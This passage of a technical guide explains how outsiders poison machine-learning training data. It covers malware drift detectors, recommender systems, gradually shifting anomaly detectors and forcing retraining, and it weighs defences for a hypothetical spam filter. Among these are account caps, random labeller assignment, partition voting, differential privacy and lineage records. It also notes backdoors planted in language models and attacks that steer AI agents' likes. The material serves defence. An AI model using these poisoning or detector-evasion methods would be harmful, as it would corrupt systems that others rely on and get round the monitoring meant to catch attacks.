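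In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied how outsiders can exploit the rule that selects new training data for a malware classifier. A second model, the drift detector, picks the files that differ most from the old training data, and the classifier's operator adds them to the new training set. The operator labels every file correctly, so the attacker can't mislabel them. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to a file-sharing service used by security companies. If the detector selects these programs, the classifier can learn to associate the pattern with harmless files. The attacker then puts the same pattern in malware to try to evade detection.

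The poisoned files must look unusual enough for the detector to select them, but the malware must look ordinary enough to avoid selection, because human analysts inspect the most unusual files (500 of them in most of the tests). Yang, Lie and Papernot found that some attacks that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the detector. For simplicity, they assumed that the attacker supplied every file added in retraining, so the results are better evidence of how the route works than of how likely an attack is to succeed.

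### Recommendations learned from clicks and purchases

Recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a person sees, learn almost entirely from users' behaviour. Attackers have long created fake accounts that click on or buy the item they want to promote. According to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), earlier research suggested that attackers usually needed to control more than 1% of a platform's accounts. Their *IndirectAD* attack uses 0.1% or 0.05%.

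IndirectAD promotes an unpopular item by linking it to another item, the trigger, that the target users are more likely to want. The attacker gives fake accounts a history of interacting with both. The recommender learns that the two go together and offers the unpopular item to people who seem likely to want the trigger. The table shows the share of target users who had the item among their top 20 recommendations, before and after the attack, for one of the three recommenders tested:

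| Public dataset | Fake accounts at 0.1% of users | Fake accounts at 0.05% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 accounts: 0% to 1.14% | 5 accounts: 0% to 0.38% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 accounts: 0.01% to 0.73% | 4 accounts: 0.01% to 0.03% |
| Steam games | 15 accounts: 0% to 0.83% | 7 accounts: 0% to 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 3 accounts: 5.36% to 6.51% | 1 account: 5.82% to 6.20% |

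The effects are real but small. The percentages for books are consistent with a test group of about 1,050 people, where 1.14% is 12 people and 0.38% is 4, so the whole result depends on a handful of users. Mao and colleagues used only public datasets, gave the attacker half of the data to practise on and didn't test the defences that platforms use against fake accounts. On a platform with a million users, 0.05% would still be 500 accounts, each needing a believable history.

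Much larger effects appear in newer recommenders that work like language models, predicting the next item's code piece by piece. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) added false shopping histories to the training data of such a model. In a dataset of industrial products, they made 1% of the histories false. When the false histories were random apart from ending with the promoted item, that item's chance of appearing in a shopper's top ten recommendations rose by only 0.1 percentage points. When a popular product came just before the promoted item, the chance rose by 43.3 points for shoppers who had just interacted with the popular product.

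The likely reason is that real shoppers who look at a popular product go on to many different products, while the false histories all lead to the same one. The attacker's product only has to appear next more often than the most common genuine choice, which may itself be rare. In one example, with 0.5% of the histories false, a metal clamp rose from outside the top 50 recommendations to first place for a shopper who had just looked at a digital caliper.

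The 43.3 points aren't comparable with IndirectAD's 1.14%, because they cover only shoppers who had just interacted with the right product. This narrow targeting also makes the attack hard to detect. Recommendations for other shoppers hardly got worse, and a standard detector caught at most 1.2% of the fake accounts when set to flag 1% of honest accounts. These experiments used only public datasets and simulated attacks.

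False clicks can do lasting damage to rankings that learn continuously from clicks, if they come early enough. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) describes attacks on two standard algorithms that repeatedly chose three films to show out of ten. The attackers first clicked on nothing, so every film looked unattractive, then clicked only on the films they wanted to promote, and then stopped. The attack took 11,265 of 500,000 rounds with one algorithm and 12,811 with the other, both under 3%, and the promoted films dominated the remaining rounds.

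Honest users couldn't correct the ranking because they rarely saw the other films. The algorithms show a film if it gets many clicks or if there is too little data to estimate its appeal reliably. By the end of the attack, they had plenty of false data that made the other films look unattractive. The number of false rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds in total would require only about 18% more false ones.

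The attackers supplied all the feedback during those early rounds, which would be hard to do on a busy site. It is more realistic for a new product or after an engineer resets the counts. The test used film ratings from the public MovieLens dataset, not clicks from a live service.

Some of the clicks now come from AI agents that manage people's accounts. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) wrote posts in stages for a simulated social network. The first stage closely matched the victim's interests, and each later stage matched them less. The network recommended posts similar to ones the agent had recently liked, so each like made posts from the next stage more likely to be recommended. After about 180 to 250 of 400 rounds, depending on the agent's model, posts from the last stage filled half the feed.

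The attackers did not need to fake any likes, because the agent supplied real ones. The attack also involved no training. The network calculated its recommendations from the agent's five most recent likes, so five new, different likes would remove the effect. If a platform also trained a model on its log of likes, the same likes would become training data from a genuine account.

### How a detector learns to accept an attack

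Many intrusion-detection systems train without labels. They learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm about anything too different. Normal traffic changes over time, so they have to keep relearning, and an attacker can exploit this by changing the traffic gradually.

In the simplest version, the detector represents each request as a point and calculates the mean of *n* normal points. It accepts a new point if it lies within a distance *r* of the mean. Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* that the attacker makes the fastest progress by placing each new point exactly *r* from the mean, in the direction of the request they eventually want to get through. The detector accepts the point as normal, and the mean moves slightly towards it.

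Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points, only attack points arrive, and the attacker needs to move the mean by 3*r*. If the detector keeps all its old data, the *k*-th attack point brings the total to 1,000 + *k* and moves the mean by *r*/(1,000 + *k*). After *i* attack points, the mean has moved by:

*r*(1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/(1,000 + *i*)) ≈ *r* ln(1 + *i*/1,000)

Setting this equal to 3*r* gives *i* = 1,000(e³ − 1), or about 19,000 points. Each point has less effect than the one before because the detector averages it with a growing amount of data.

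If the detector instead drops a random old point whenever a new one arrives, the total stays at 1,000. The mean moves by the difference between the new point and the dropped one, divided by 1,000. On average the dropped point lies at the current mean, so each attack point moves the mean by *r*/1,000, and the attacker needs only about 3,000 points. Dropping the oldest point is no safer, and at first it is worse, because the mean has already moved away from the legitimate points being dropped, so each replacement shifts it by more than *r*/1,000 on average.

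A detector that keeps every data point is harder for an attacker to shift, but it also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes and recovers more slowly from an attack. Suppose an engineer notices the attack and makes the detector accept legitimate points again. A detector that drops random points then needs about 2,300 legitimate points to undo nine-tenths of the shift, while one that kept every point needs about 180,000 unless the engineer finds and removes the attack points.

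Honest traffic usually arrives during an attack too, and it pulls the mean back. Let the attacker supply a fraction ν of the points, and let *D* be the distance the mean has moved, measured in units of *r*. With each arriving point, the attacker pushes the mean outwards by ν/*n* on average and honest traffic pulls it back by (1 − ν)*D*/*n*. The two cancel when:

*D* = ν/(1 − ν)

The mean is not expected to move past this distance, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move it by only about 0.05*r*, and would need at least 75% to move it by 3*r*.

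Real attacks may not need to move the mean nearly so far. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of attack against requests recorded at a research institute's web server. The malicious requests were only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the accepted region, so the attacker needed between 5% and 15% of the traffic. For one attack, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation that attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. This agreement is good evidence for the formula, although the data came from a single server. Supplying 15% of the traffic would be much easier on a quiet site than on a busy one.

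The formula assumes that the detector always accepts honest points. If the mean moves far enough, the detector starts to reject them, and they no longer pull the mean back. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010; journal version 2012), a longer version of the work by Kloft and Laskov, adds a limit on false alarms. When honest requests cause too many alarms, the system loads a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. With a low limit, the attacker can get only slightly further than ν/(1 − ν).

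The limit also lets outsiders influence when the detector learns. Somebody has to decide which alarms are false, and an attacker could send odd but harmless requests to push the number of false alarms over the limit. The detector would then stop learning, perhaps just as legitimate traffic was changing.

### Alarms that start or stop training

Outsiders can influence the timing of most automatic pipelines. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automating machine learning, lists events that commonly start or stop training, and each gives an outsider something to exploit:

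| Event | What the pipeline does | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduled time arrives | Retrains | Send false records just before it |
| New data becomes available | Retrains | Supply the new data |
| The model's performance gets worse | Retrains | Complain, or react badly to good results |
| The statistics of the data change significantly | Retrains | Send many unusual records |
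| The data has unexpected fields or values | Stops until engineers investigate | Send malformed records to keep an old model in use |

Automatic retraining can be easy to trigger. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026), a detector of attacks on websites retrained itself when its accuracy score fell below 90%. Three new kinds of attack lowered the score from 0.905 to 0.465. The detector retrained as designed, which raised the score to 0.811 on a mix of old and new attacks. But anybody who can attack the website in a new way can also make the detector retrain, and then knows roughly what kind of data it will retrain on.

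An attacker can exploit this. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes faking a change in the data so that a model adapts to poisoned examples, and adding poisoned examples during a real change to misdirect the adaptation. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used drift detectors can also miss some changes entirely.

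Drift alarms are therefore weak evidence of whether an attack is under way. *Online AutoML* (2026) found no clear overlap, in experiments on network data, between the alarms and the examples whose labels an attacker had reversed. Engineers who rely on these alarms to detect poisoning will waste time on alarms unrelated to attacks and miss attacks that raise no alarm.

A fixed schedule stops outsiders from choosing when training starts, but it lets them plan ahead, as Wikipedia editors could before a snapshot. It may also sacrifice little accuracy. In 320 experiments, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found that retraining only after a drift alarm was slightly less accurate than retraining at regular intervals. Waiting for an alarm does save computing. However, *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) points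 out that alarm thresholds need tuning, because one that suits current conditions can start training too often or too rarely when conditions change.

When the mail provider's complaint monitor starts an early run, the cut-off time it sets for the records matters more than the early start. Genuine records about the newsletter have a total weight of 1,000 a day. If they arrive evenly and the cut-off keeps only those from the last three hours, their total weight is 125. An attacker who saves up false reports, sends them all at once and then floods the help page with complaints would need just over 125 subscribed accounts instead of just over 1,000.

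## Controls where outside data enters

The mail provider can easily fix its complaint monitor by having it alert an engineer instead of starting a training run. Outsiders can then no longer influence the cut-off time, and an attack on the newsletter again takes just over 1,000 subscribed accounts instead of just over 125. The provider can't remove most other routes this way, because it needs the data they carry. It has to limit outsiders' influence over the content, label, selection, weight or timing of that data.

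An attacker who knows about a control will try to get round it. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) warn that most defences work against only one kind of attack, and that few researchers have tested them against attackers who know how they work.

### Content

Outlier filtering drops records that look very different from others with the same label because, as Cinà and colleagues explain, a poisoned record has to be unusual to change the model much. An attacker can make smaller changes that pass the filter, but each record then has less effect, so the attack needs more records. An attacker can also send many similar records so that none looks unusual, as in the simulated attack on TikTok.

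The filter also removes legitimate records. Dropping the most unusual 1% of the provider's messages would remove about 20,000 a night, possibly including all the mail in a language that few customers use and the first examples of a new scam. The provider could send these messages to its paid labellers instead, but labelling them would take all of the labellers' time.

### Labels

Assigning messages at random gives paid labellers less opportunity to deliberately mislabel a message they have chosen. Suppose the labelling tool gives each message to two labellers and drops the message if they disagree, so that the 20,000 labels cover 10,000 messages. Five colluding labellers who could choose their messages would supply both labels on 1,000 of them a night. With random assignment, two of the five would get the same message only about 82 times a night.

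With this control, the provider gets labels for half as many messages and loses the ones that honest people disagree about, which are often the most informative. An attacker can respond by getting more labeller accounts. One person with 15 of the 50 accounts would control both labels on about 860 messages.

A chat service could make it harder for attackers to teach its model a false fact by voting. If the service trained only on votes from randomly chosen people who hadn't written the prompt, attackers would rarely get to vote on their own examples. However, strangers would then read users' conversations, so the service would need permission and a way to remove private details.

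### Selection

Marshall and colleagues include a method called Reject On Negative Impact in their advice on poisoning. It tests a batch of new records before training on it:

1. Train one filter on data the provider already trusts.
2. Train another on the same data plus the new batch.
3. Test both on trusted messages.
4. Reject the batch if the second filter does worse by more than a set margin.

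In tests on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, this check prevented some attacks. But checking the provider's nightly records in batches of 1,000 would take about 2,000 extra training runs. An attacker can also spread false records thinly, so no single batch does much harm.

Testing how each batch changes accuracy is weakest against narrow attacks. Suppose the trusted test set has 10,000 messages and two of them are copies of the newsletter. A batch that makes the filter block the newsletter lowers its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. The provider has to look at results for each sender separately to notice the attack.

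The method also needs a test set that outsiders can't influence. The random sample of mail proposed for the launch check would work, as long as the staff who label it can't see users' reports. Senders still write the messages, but they can't choose which ones the provider samples. Five people labelling 400 messages a day each could label 10,000 in a working week.

### Weight

Limiting the weight each account can contribute makes large attacks more expensive. If an account costs *c* and can contribute a weight of at most *L* a night, an attacker who needs a total weight of *A* must spend about *cA*/*L*. At a hypothetical price of $0.50 an account, a weight of 1,000 costs $25 when each account can send 20 reports, and $500 when each can send only one.

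The provider can raise *c* by requiring a phone number, or by ignoring reports from accounts less than a month old. Attackers can respond by buying old accounts or stealing real ones, and reusing them every night until somebody notices. New customers have to wait before their reports count, and people without a phone number may never qualify.

A weight of zero is the strictest limit. The provider could stop training on inferred labels and use them only to monitor the filter, so that a sudden rise in unread deletions alerts an engineer. This closes the route through deletions only if the signal also stays out of automatic decisions about when to train. It also removes 400,000 of the total weight of 1,000,000, which increases everyone else's share. One paid labeller's share, for example, rises from 0.4% to about 0.67%.

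### Voting among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that splits the training records into groups, trains a separate model on each group and has the models vote on every new item. Adding or removing one record affects only one group and therefore at most one vote, so the method can guarantee that an individual answer will withstand a limited number of such changes.

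To get a guarantee about accounts instead of records, the mail provider would assign each account to a group by a fixed formula based on its account number. All of an account's reports and deletions would then go to the same model. Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 that a message is spam. At worst, each corrupt account turns one "spam" vote into "not spam". After 119 such changes the vote is 501 to 499, still "spam", and a 120th would produce a tie. In general, if *a* models vote for the winner and *b* for the runner-up, up to (*a* − *b* − 1)/2 corrupt accounts, rounded down, cannot change the answer.

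The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker chooses the false labels, but only if each account affects a single model. It doesn't cover mail senders, because a spammer who writes to 10,000 customers gets text into almost every group. An alarm that changed the cut-off time for all the models would also break the guarantee.

Each model learns from much less data, which can make the answers worse. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories:

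| Number of models | Accuracy | Added or removed records that at least half the test photos could withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as fewer than half the answers were correct |

Using more models raises the maximum possible guarantee, but here the models also made more mistakes, so the typical photo was less well protected. On handwritten digits, an easier task, 1,200 models were still 95.9% accurate, and the predictions for at least half the images could withstand 448 changes to the training data.

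If an attacker can change only the labels, every model can safely start by training on all the photos without their labels. This way, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and predictions for at least half the photos could withstand 392 false labels. The mail provider can't rely on this version because strangers write its messages.

The standard guarantee assumes that one corrupt record can change a model's vote. *EnsembleCert*, a method from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), instead uses information about the models' inner workings to calculate the most that false labels can change the vote.

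Computing time depends on the size of the models. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model smaller as they added more. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours, against 5.3 hours for one large model, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. They also found that the amount of training data limits how many models a developer can use without losing accuracy. With 1,000 models, the mail provider would have only about 2,000 records a night for each.

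Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models guarantees safety from only 499 corrupt accounts. The newsletter attack needs more than 1,000 accounts when each can report the newsletter only once. Voting would help more against accounts that send many reports, but a simple cap on reports per account would also limit their influence. Unlike a cap, the voting guarantee covers every possible false label, but for this filter that probably doesn't justify training 1,000 models.

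Ghitu and Wicker (2026) provide the best recent evidence for language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of AI agents using tools into 500 groups and trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. Together, the 500 copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. In the typical test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the combined system produce a different valid tool call.

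An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Ghitu and Wicker point out that running the models in parallel would remove the delay, but that would mean paying for more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the typical guarantee fell to 163 examples. The guarantee covers only the added training, so if someone had poisoned the original model, all 500 copies would have inherited the problem.

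Voting can also help where the guarantee is too weak to apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, which almost certainly put false examples in all 20 of their groups. In the worst case for a single model, the attack worked 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one published attack, which was not designed to defeat the vote.

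### Differential privacy

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The usual method limits how much each record can change the model and adds random noise to the combined changes. The noise makes training random, so every outcome, such as tonight's filter blocking the newsletter, has a probability.

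If the limit applies to whole accounts, adding or removing one account can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. A second account can multiply it by up to e^ε again, so *k* accounts can multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1, 20 accounts can raise a probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this reasoning to prove limits on what a poisoning attack can achieve.

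The protection weakens quickly as accounts are added. If the filter would otherwise have a 1% chance of blocking the newsletter, 20 corrupt accounts could raise it to at most 7.4%. With 47 accounts the bound passes 100% and no longer guarantees anything, although the attack might still fail. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, attacks worked once they could change enough records, but the protection seemed stronger than the theory predicted. Most practical systems use a weaker version that also allows a small extra probability, δ.

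Many published guarantees apply to records, not accounts. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this protects users unevenly when some contribute more than others. Under such a guarantee, a poisoner who submits 20 reports from one account also gets the same factor of 7.4 as one who submits a single report from each of 20 accounts.

Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, describe how to apply differential privacy to all of a user's data. The developer first limits the number of examples from each user, discarding the rest, and usually has to add much more noise than when protecting single records. Fine-tuning a model with 350 million parameters this way still gave better results than no fine-tuning, but Ganesh and Charles say the problem gets worse as models grow.

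Noise distorts rare signals the most. If each account can change one of the filter's totals by at most 2, a standard way to get ε = 0.1 for that total is to add random noise with an average size of 2/0.1 = 20. This hardly matters for a newsletter with a genuine weight of 1,000, but it can easily reverse the result for a small charity with a weight of 10. A real filter has thousands of such totals and would need more noise.

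Google's VaultGemma shows how much performance a larger model can lose with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters entirely with differential privacy. It scored 11.2% on a test of trivia questions, compared with 39.8% for a similar-sized Google model trained without it. They describe it as about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Careful planning can reduce the computation needed, and *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) reports savings of 5 to 100 times over baseline set-ups.

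VaultGemma's differential-privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each 1,024-token passage. This is useful for privacy, and tests found no memorised training text. It guarantees very little against poisoning, because three passages could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e⁶, or about 400. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

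Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private training also makes models state more falsehoods. In one experiment, they tried to teach invented facts to GPT-2, a small language model. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. When ε was 13 or lower, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Yet even at ε = 13, the guarantee is practically useless against a single poisoned record, because e¹³ is more than 400,000. The experiment used only a few invented facts, and noise usually does less harm in large datasets.

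So far, voting looks practical for adding a narrow skill to a modest language model if the developer can pay to run hundreds of copies. Differential privacy is practical for protecting personal data in models of around a billion parameters. No published work has shown that either method gives a useful guarantee against poisoning for the full training of a leading model.

### Timing

Holding new data back for a week gives the provider time to find false accounts before the filter learns from their reports. The delay helps only if someone looks for those accounts during that week, because a patient attacker can send the reports a week earlier. The delay also means that a three-day spam campaign would be over before the filter learned anything from reports about it.

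Wang and Feizi mention a version of voting in which each model learns from a different period. Suppose the provider trained 30 filters, each on a different day's data, and they voted 27 to 3 to deliver the newsletter. An attack would have to corrupt at least 12 days of data to change the result, no matter how many accounts took part. However, a new kind of spam would need to appear on 16 days before most of the filters could recognise it.

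A person can also approve each new model before release. This takes time, which matters for a product like Composer that Cursor can update several times a day. An attack can still get through if the reviewer sees only overall accuracy. The reviewer should see which decisions have changed and have the authority to stop the release.

Rollback means going back to an older model after something goes wrong. Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team can do this and whether it can isolate the bad data and retrain. The provider needs to be able to do both, because if the false reports are still in its tables, the next night's training may repeat the damage. It also needs a record of where each report came from to remove the right ones. An older filter won't recognise recent spam, so a spammer might benefit from provoking a rollback. If the attack was slow, the provider may have to go back a long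 way to find a clean version.

### Three controls for the spam filter

Besides fixing the complaint monitor, the provider could reasonably start with these controls:

- **A cap on accounts.** Each user account can contribute a total weight of at most 2 a night. If its records add up to more, the training-set builder reduces them all in proportion.
- **Two labellers per message.** The labelling tool assigns the labellers at random, and the provider uses the label only if they agree.
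- **A release check for each regular sender.** The launch check runs the new filter and the current one on recent mail from every regular sender. If the new filter would start or stop blocking a sender, a person looks at the messages before the change applies to that sender.

Suppose the cap lowers the total weight of users' records from 800,000 to 600,000. If honest labellers each make independent mistakes on 10% of messages, two of them agree on 8,200 of 10,000 messages, which together have a weight of 82,000. The training set's total weight is then 682,000. A lying labeller gets a false label accepted only when the other labeller makes a mistake, which happens on about 40 of 400 messages.

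| Contributor, each with 0.4% before | New weight | New share |
|---|---|---|
| One paid labeller | About 400 | 0.06% |
| 200 accounts with 20 reports each | 400 | 0.06% |
| 80 accounts with 200 behavioural labels each | 160 | 0.02% |

These shares are much smaller, but the number of accounts an attacker needs doesn't always go up. If the cap reduces the genuine weight on each subject by a quarter as well, the figures are:

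| Attack | Accounts needed before | Accounts needed now |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers falsely report the newsletter | Just over 1,000 | Just over 750 |
| Accounts falsely report imitations of the newsletter | Just over 50 | Just over 375 |
| Accounts mark the spammer's new advert "not spam" | 101 | Just over 750 |

The first attack has become easier, because the cap reduces the weight of honest users' reports but doesn't affect an attacker who sends only one report per account. The newsletter therefore depends on the release check, which needs no labels from users and would show that the new filter blocks a sender whose mail the old one delivered. If the provider has 50,000 regular senders and the decision changes for one in 1,000 each night, a reviewer has 50 cases a night, or about four hours' work at five minutes each.

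An attacker could try to change the newsletter's score slowly, so the provider should also compare the new filter with one from a month earlier. Someone could also cause many changes to overwhelm the reviewer, and spam from a regular sender's stolen account could keep arriving until the reviewer reaches the case.

New senders are probably the largest remaining risk, because the release check has no earlier decision about them to compare against. An attacker with just over 750 accounts could still get a new advert into inboxes, at least until honest users report it. Small organisations that write too rarely to count as regular senders also remain exposed to false reports.

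### Honest minorities and new spam

Controls like these can also reduce the influence of honest people. If 119 corrupt accounts can't change the result of a 620 to 380 vote, 119 honest customers who notice that the answer is wrong can't either. Suppose 300 customers receive a scam in a minority language and all report it. If there are 1,000 models, the reports reach at most 300 of them, so the correct answer can lose the vote 700 to 300 even if every model that receives a report learns from it. Differential privacy has the same problem because it limits every account's influence, whether or not the account is honest.

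This objection is strong against outlier filters, heavy noise and voting among many models, but much weaker against the cap. The 300 customers send one report each, so the cap doesn't reduce their weight, and their share of the training set goes up because heavy reporters now count for less. The cap does reduce the influence of people who carefully report a lot of spam every day, but the provider could give them a higher cap once its staff have checked a random sample of their reports.

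Delays are harder to justify for a spam filter, because spam changes quickly and a week of missed scams may do more damage than an occasional false campaign. The three controls therefore let the provider keep training every night. The release check may delay decisions about regular senders by a few hours, but the filter can start blocking a new sender the next morning.

To help small groups, the provider could set aside 500 of the 10,000 messages that labellers check each night for mail that a few users report but the filter still delivers. The reports would affect only which messages get checked, not how they are labelled. A malicious group could waste some of those 500 places, so the provider should limit how many each account can use. Labellers could then review what the 300 customers report even if other users outnumber them, provided the labellers can read the customers' language.

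## Checking the diagram and tracing a fault back to its source

The mail provider's new controls have already made its diagram out of date. The complaint monitor now alerts an engineer, so its arrow to the training-set builder should be removed. The launch check now tests filters on recent mail, so it needs an arrow from the message store. Other diagrams are wrong from the start, because people draw what they think a system does.

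### Comparing the diagram with the running system

Engineers can check a diagram against records that the system already keeps. They start with the training set and work backwards, as they did when drawing it:

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Every account that could write to a store, including ones nobody has used yet | Whether an account ever uses its permission |
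| Scheduled jobs | Programs that run regularly, and when | A script that someone runs by hand |
| Query logs | What has actually read or changed each table | A yearly job, if the log covers only 90 days |

*Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) describes an early tool for automatically comparing a data-flow diagram with the program it represents. One large Microsoft project had more than 1,400 of these diagrams, too many to check by hand. The tool extracted the function calls from compiled programs, then used rules to turn them into a second diagram. For example, calls to certain Windows functions whose names began with "Reg" became a data store called Registry, the Windows database of settings. The tool then compared the two diagrams and marked each flow as convergent (in both), divergent (only in the program)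 or absent (only in the designer's diagram).

Even the diagram of Minesweeper, a small game, left out Game Explorer, which enforced parental controls, and the Registry. For part of a large operating system, the first attempts at checking the diagram found 11 convergent flows, 44 divergent and 30 absent. Most of the differences came from how the researchers had grouped the functions, and an hour with a developer and a few emails were enough to explain them all. In one case, the threat model should have mentioned that a program saved its settings by launching another program, though this wasn't a security flaw.

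The third case was a program that looks up internet addresses. Its threat model referred to files that no longer existed. The tool produced a rough new diagram within minutes. An unexpected arrow in it led Abi-Antoun and colleagues to a function whose documentation discouraged its use because of security loopholes, and the developers agreed to act.

One query can copy a whole table in a training pipeline, so function calls are less informative there, but the same three categories work with query logs. Suppose the mail provider's logs show an old import job adding a partner company's complaints to the crowd-report table. That flow is divergent, and the provider should either add it to the diagram or stop the job. An absent flow may be harmless, like the monitor's old arrow. But if the diagram shows a cap on each account's weight and no running program applies one, the provider lacks a control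 it relies on.

The tool also let users dismiss a difference if they gave a reason, and it flagged the dismissal as suspicious if the underlying calls later changed. Pipelines need a similar check, because a reason like "this job only copies test data" may stop being true.

### Sending a marked record

Logs can show that a job read a table, but not whether a particular row passed the job's rules. To find out, the provider can send a harmless marked record down each route. For example, an engineer sends a test account a message consisting of one invented word and presses "report spam". The next day, the engineer searches the training set for the word and checks the label, weight and account number. Genuine mail never contains the word, so what the filter learns about it doesn't affect customers.

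Each route needs a different word. If the engineer deletes a message unread and its word turns up with a weight of 1 instead of 0.25, the builder is probably treating deletions as reports. The paid-label route is harder to test because the labelling tool is unlikely to select the message. An engineer can add the message to the labellers' queue by hand, but that tests only the part of the route after selection.

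Routes that should be closed also need testing. If a company lets users opt out of training, an engineer could use an opted-out account and check that none of its data reaches the training set.

A marked record that arrives proves that the route exists, but a missing one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. If a selection rule keeps one record in ten at random, a single marked record has a 90% chance of being dropped, and the engineer would need to send 29 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a language model, it is better to remove the marked text before training, because Souly and colleagues used repeated nonsense strings to plant a backdoor.

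### When to redraw

Some changes to a product should automatically send someone back to the diagram:

| Change | What to correct |
|---|---|
| A new feedback button | Add the flow from users, and note who controls the content and the label |
| A new supplier | Add the supplier as an external entity, along with anyone it gets data from |
| A new data policy | Correct the rule that decides whose data enters training |
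| A new reward signal | Add the process that calculates it and everything that process reads |
| A new retraining schedule | Correct the delay on each flow, and note who can trigger a run |

A team that reviews its diagram only when the infrastructure changes will miss some of these, such as a policy change like GitHub's.

The provider could also automate part of the check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a lineage system fed by events from OpenLineage, an open standard for recording which datasets a job reads and writes each time it runs. These reads and writes correspond to the arrows into and out of a process on a data-flow diagram. The launch check could hold back a new filter if tonight's events included a read or write missing from the diagram. It would miss any job that doesn't send events, so engineers also need to look at access rights.

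### Lineage records

OpenLineage events usually describe whole tables. If the provider discovers 200 false accounts, it needs to find the individual rows they contributed, which takes a lineage record for each training example. Terms vary here. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "lineage" for changes to data over time and "provenance" for its origin, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats lineage as one part of provenance. An investigator needs both the origin and the changes:

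| What to store with each example | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The sender, and a digital fingerprint of the text | Finding everything one sender wrote, and noticing later changes to it |
| The account or labeller behind the label, and any supplier | Finding everything one contributor labelled |
| The route and the time of entry | Limiting a search to the route and dates of an attack |
| The original label and each later change, with the name of whoever made it | Finding labels that a reviewer or an intruder altered |
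| The weight, and the version of each selection rule | Explaining why the record got in and how much it counted |
| Every training run that used the example | Identifying which filters may be affected |

Text that a model wrote also needs entries for the model's version, the prompt, the prompt's author, and any reward the text received.

At 200 bytes per example, lineage for 2,020,000 examples takes up about 400 megabytes a night, or roughly 150 gigabytes a year, so storage costs little. Privacy is a bigger problem because the records show what each customer reported and deleted. The provider could replace account numbers with codes and keep the key separately, but once it destroys the key, it can no longer find a particular person's records.

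Intruders might also try to alter the lineage. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed, append-only ledger in which whoever makes a change signs it. This makes secret changes much harder.

Lineage is much harder to reconstruct for data from outside. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular datasets used in the later stages of language-model training. They then traced each dataset's sources and found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One dataset, open-instruct-v1, had a redundancy rate of 46% because it had taken in overlapping sources. Another, Caco-1.3M, contained about 38% of the problems from a mathematics test called Omni-Math. Its makers hadn't included the test, but the problems had come in through other datasets.

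A poisoned record could spread in the same way, and might be counted twice if it arrived through two sources. Li and colleagues can trace only links that somebody documented, and they send uncertain ones to a human expert. A developer who downloads a dataset should therefore remember that a map like theirs may omit some sources.

### Why deleting the data isn't enough

The provider can delete the false records from the training set once it finds them, but a filter already trained on them keeps the weights it learned. Subtracting the weight updates that the false records caused doesn't fully undo their effect, because the records also affected later updates.

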